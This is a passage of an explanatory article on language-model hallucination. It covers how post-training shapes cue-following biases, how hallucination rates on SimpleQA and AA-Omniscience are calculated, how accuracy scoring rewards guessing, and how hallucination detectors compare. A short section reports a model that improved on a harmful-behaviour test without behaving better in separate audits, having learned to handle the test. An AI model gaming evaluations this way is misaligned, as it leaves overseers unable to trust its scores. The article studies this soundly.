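Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish the origin of a mechanism from the strength of the behaviour. Pre-training can produce attention heads that follow cues, and post-training can determine when the model uses them and how much they affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues' results support this distinction for multiple-choice questions. It also fits the biases that Itzhak and colleagues found only after fine-tuning, although they didn't look for the mechanism inside the models.

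Post-training can increase or reduce the effects of pre-trained biases. In Tulu and OLMo-2, the final stage increased the effect of cues. But post-training has also taught models to decline questions about unfamiliar names, which reduces hallucination. Later training that rewards guessing can make them less likely to decline.

None of these experiments changed only the pre-training text, which would be the most direct way to connect a bias in a finished assistant to particular patterns in that text. Itzhak and colleagues considered doing this but rejected it as too expensive. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of connection on a small scale, using random tokens.

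### Training a bias away

If a bias depends on a mechanism from pre-training, later training could remove the mechanism or only stop the model from using it in certain situations. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four training methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four reward a model for giving the same answer with and without a cue. The cues were suggested answers that always came before the question.

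All four methods made the models follow such cues less often. But the training left the mechanism in place, since patching the original cue-following heads still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. With two of the methods, most of the change was in the layers before those heads, which suggests that training reduced how much of the cue reached them.

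The improvement was usually large when the cue came before the answer options, as in training. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors in both models, and a third made Llama slightly worse. One method, based on reinforcement learning, kept much more of its improvement in Llama.

On questions that the models got wrong by themselves, correct cues also lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This isn't surprising, because a model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring every cue, and 80% of the cues in training were wrong. A test with only wrong cues would miss the reduced influence of correct ones, much as a test with only active car-wash questions misses over-caution.

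A direct intervention had the same drawback. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its normal weight. This removed 75% of the caving that the suggestion had caused, but also 76% of the improvement that correct suggestions had brought.

The effects of training often fail to carry over to new situations in larger systems too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In one case from Anthropic's research, described in the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of May and June*, training a model on situations similar to a test of harmful behaviour improved its score on that test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A good score after such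 training may therefore show only that the model has learned to handle the test.

These cases concern harmful behaviour rather than factual errors, but the same problem could affect attempts to reduce hallucination. For instance, a model that has learned to decline questions about unfamiliar people may still invent a paper by a famous person.

Tendencies that a model acquires before post-training don't always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Midtraining on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason in post-training. More realistic tests, in which the model worked as a chatbot or an agent, showed no substantial difference between training on documents about well-behaved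 AI and on documents about misaligned AI. This result doesn't contradict the cross-tuning experiments, because a short period of training on extra documents may leave a much weaker tendency than an association that recurs throughout the pre-training text.

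## How hallucination is scored, and what the scores reward

Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess, so post-training may preserve the guessing that pre-training produced. Tests also count wrong answers differently, so published hallucination rates for the same model can vary widely.

### Three rates from one set of answers

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular politician was vice president. A grader marks each reply as correct, wrong or not attempted. The table uses results that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025 for two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. The last three rows show different ways to calculate a hallucination rate from the same replies.

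| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

Kalai and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which estimates how often someone who asks this kind of question will get a false answer. The share of attempted questions answered wrongly is more useful to a reader who already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. A third measure divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, and it shows how often a model that fails to give the right answer makes something up instead of admitting that it doesn't know. When o4-mini failed to give the right answer, it almost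 always made something up.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses this last kind of rate in AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstentions ($a$). They then calculate three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

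$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A partially correct reply is accurate but not detailed enough. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct. Such replies count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but never as hallucinations.

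Even one publisher can report inconsistent hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the test's launch announcement, gave two rates for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 28% and 26%. Its definition of the hallucination rate left out partial answers. Leaving them out of the denominator could produce a gap of this size, but so could a typing error.

### Few wrong answers, a high hallucination rate

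In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 79 − 67 = 12% of Fable's answers were wrong. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, which makes its hallucination rate

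$$\frac{12}{21} \approx 57\%$$

Artificial Analysis rounds its published scores, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

The lowest listed rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. Fable's rate is fourteen times as high, but it doesn't give fourteen times as many false answers, because the two rates have different denominators. Fable holds the top three places at different settings, and the third of them scored 64, so Carbon's net score can't be above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon's accuracy can then be at most about 66%, and between 1% and 4% of all its answers must be wrong, compared with 12% of Fable's. Fable therefore gives both more right answers and more wrong answers than Carbon.

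A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% but answered just 16% of the questions correctly.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. A later version correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one declined, still declines the other 10, and gets the same 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate is now 10/20, or 50%, even though its net score has risen from 50 to 70.

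A September comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026) shows a milder form of this effect. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so the nine-point difference in hallucination rate exaggerates how much more the newer model guessed. The additional right and wrong answers cancelled out, leaving both models with a net score of about 43.

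Because of this property of the rate, a model can lose points on a larger score by answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. At 79% correct and 12% wrong, Fable 5.2 gets 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points from the two. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 60%, and the total would fall to 10.00. The loss is tiny, and replacing wrong answers with right ones would still raise the total. The net score, by contrast, would rise from 67 to 68 with the extra correct answers.

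### Different questions, instructions and graders

The scores depend on the choice of questions as much as on the formula. A software agent writes the AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues test them on leading models to keep the set difficult. The results are therefore a poor measure of how often models hallucinate on the questions people usually ask.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000. It removed questions that models had largely mastered and 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous ones. Most models scored lower on the new set, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores between the two versions.

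Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 30. If the testers remove 30 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 50% to 29% and its net score from 30 to 0, although the model hasn't changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 40%, because that rate excludes questions the model answers correctly.

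Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, which would raise its score without making it more reliable in general. The new version therefore has a public and a private part. When it launched, the net scores of 86 models showed an average difference of 0.2 points between the two parts, so they are about equally hard. If a later model does much better on the public part, its developers may have trained it on those questions.

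The instructions differ between tests too. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident and a statement that declining is better than answering wrongly. The standard SimpleQA prompt contains only the question, so a model that follows instructions well could look cautious on AA-Omniscience and reckless on SimpleQA. Both tests use a language model to grade the replies, and the grader for AA-Omniscience has changed since 2025.

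### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Only correct answers earn points under accuracy scoring, so in the earlier birthday example even a random date had a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues ran both models again to find out whether o4-mini knows more or just guesses more. They tested each model with and without a statement that only correct answers earn credit and that it should guess if unsure.

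| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing. The results also suggest that GPT-5-mini had been declining questions it would mostly have got wrong. It attempted another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

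Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten that feature in influential leaderboards, and only WildBench gives any. Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its scoring instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

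One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also asks models how confident they are and reports their calibration error. Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gives only false answers has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence.

### Setting a price on wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

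$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. The break-even probability, $t$, is $L/(1+L)$, which can be rearranged to give the penalty for any chosen threshold:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For example, if developers want a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is then 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. If the penalty were only 1 point, the expected score would be 0.2, and the model should answer. A 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9 points.

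Testers can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. Under a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers, so it again scores higher by declining.

The AA-Omniscience net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be fine for a pub quiz, but it is far too low when an error could be dangerous, as with the load limit of a lift. The penalty can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon answered 60% of questions correctly and 1.6% incorrectly. Fable 5.2 would beat it by 67 to 58 with a penalty of 1, but Carbon would win by 55 to 43 with a penalty of 3.

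Penalizing wrong answers doesn't by itself make a score easy to interpret. A model that declines every question gets a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Accuracy and the share of wrong answers are therefore worth reporting alongside any net score.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

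A penalty for wrong answers can't influence a model's answer during a test unless the penalty is in the model's input. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rules in the question. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

An experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA tested which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers a question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know".

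Each pair of figures in the table shows the result first without this consistency check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy, rules not stated | Wrong answers, rules not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told that errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
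| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rules, the check improved every model's score, whether or not errors were penalized.

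The case for open rubrics is weaker than this pattern suggests, for two reasons. First, declining made no sense when the models had to guess, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a procedure in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The gains in the "told to guess" column therefore come from a second attempt rather than from declining. Second, the check also raised every model's score when the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer without telling the models (from 5 to 28 for GPT-5, for example). A hidden penalty would have been enough to make the check look worthwhile.

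Even without the check, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. The models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But they didn't decline often enough. When the prompt set the penalty at 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

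The experiment involved no training. It shows that open rubrics would favour one method of reducing hallucination, but it doesn't show that developers would adopt such methods or that models trained with open rubrics would hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to decline when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation, just as other kinds of training have changed behaviour only in situations similar to the training examples.

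There is also little direct evidence of how much accuracy-based tests have contributed to hallucination. The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic, but measuring its effect would require training the same base model under different scoring rules and comparing the results.

### Tests of recall and tests of faithfulness

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience measure recall. Models have no documents or search tools during AA-Omniscience, so they have to answer from memory. A faithfulness test supplies a document and checks whether the reply stays true to it. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

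Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 tests faithfulness in legal work. AI agents produce documents for 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three language models checks each document against a list of criteria, and the test also compares the document with the source documents. If two of the three judges find that a document meets every criterion, the agent earns two thirds of a point for the task. According to Artificial Analysis, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

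This rule discourages an agent from adding invented details that nobody asked for, since a single one can make it fail the whole task. But the agent still has an incentive to guess details that the criteria require. Leaving one out scores zero, just as declining to answer does under accuracy, while a guess might be right and can't score any lower.

MLCR-AA, a test with 60 questions about long medical records, uses a slightly different standard. An answer passes only if a majority of three language models judge that it is complete and contains no claim that contradicts the record. A claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts could apparently pass. MLCR-AA might therefore not count an invented allergy as a hallucination when the patient has none on file, even if another test would.

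A test that gives a model a document doesn't necessarily measure whether the model's answers are faithful to it. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long professional documents, and a language model grades each answer against specific criteria. Artificial Analysis doesn't give the grader the document, so the grader may miss an invented claim that none of the criteria cover.

### Detecting hallucinations automatically

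All these tests need a reference answer or a source document. Ordinary use often involves neither, so researchers have looked for signs of hallucination that software can detect while a model is running.

One method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning rather than wording. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "It opened in 1924" and "1924", and calculates

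$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a town's library opened. If five answers say 1924, three say 1931 and two say 1928, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten say 1924, it is zero. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. The consistency check in the open-rubric experiment works on the same principle, with only two answers.

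This method should work well for facts that a model never learned, because the model's guesses tend to vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. But the method fails if a model gives the same false answer every time. If the library opened in 1931, ten answers of "1924" have an entropy of zero and are all wrong. Errors that come from a strong association are likely to repeat in this way.

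A second method is to train a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. The probe can work on a single answer and might catch an error that the model makes consistently. However, this method requires labelled answers and access to the activations, and a probe trained on one kind of question may not work on another.

The third method is to check the answer against evidence. A separate model reads a document and estimates whether it supports the claim. This can work regardless of how confident the original model was, but only if the document is the right one.

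### Eight detectors on Scientist QA

Hu and colleagues compared detectors of all three kinds on Scientist QA, in which a model chooses between two similar scientists based on a description and one deciding fact. The detectors had to identify which answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, were wrong.

The table gives each detector's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column covers only questions where the model had gotten the deciding fact right for both scientists.

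| Detector | What it uses | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement between answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SeSE | Disagreement between answers | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Disagreement between answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| ICR Probe | Internal activations | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| Aiersilan-style probe | Internal activations | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| SAPLMA | Internal activations | 0.657 | 0.671 |
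| MiniCheck, unilateral | Full profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Full profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to Hu and colleagues, the detectors that used no evidence did poorly because the model was confident in many of its wrong answers. The probes did somewhat better, especially when the model knew both facts, but they still often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

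The scores of 0.528 and 0.987 are not directly comparable because MiniCheck had more information than the other detectors. After the model had answered, MiniCheck received the scientists' full profiles, which contain the information needed to settle the question. The other detectors had only what the model produced or computed. When Hu and colleagues gave larger models the profiles before they answered, the models made almost no errors, so most of MiniCheck's advantage probably comes from the profiles rather than from a better way of detecting hallucinations.

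A fairer comparison would give the evidence checker only the documents a search engine found for each question. Its score would then also reflect failed searches and unreliable web pages. The published score is more relevant to tasks such as summarising a contract, where the right document is already available.

Scientist QA is also an especially hard test for semantic entropy. A familiar association can lead a model to the same wrong name every time, and with only two names to choose from, even a model that guesses at random will often repeat a name. The result therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy would do as badly on birthdays or other facts that a model never learned, where wrong answers can vary much more.
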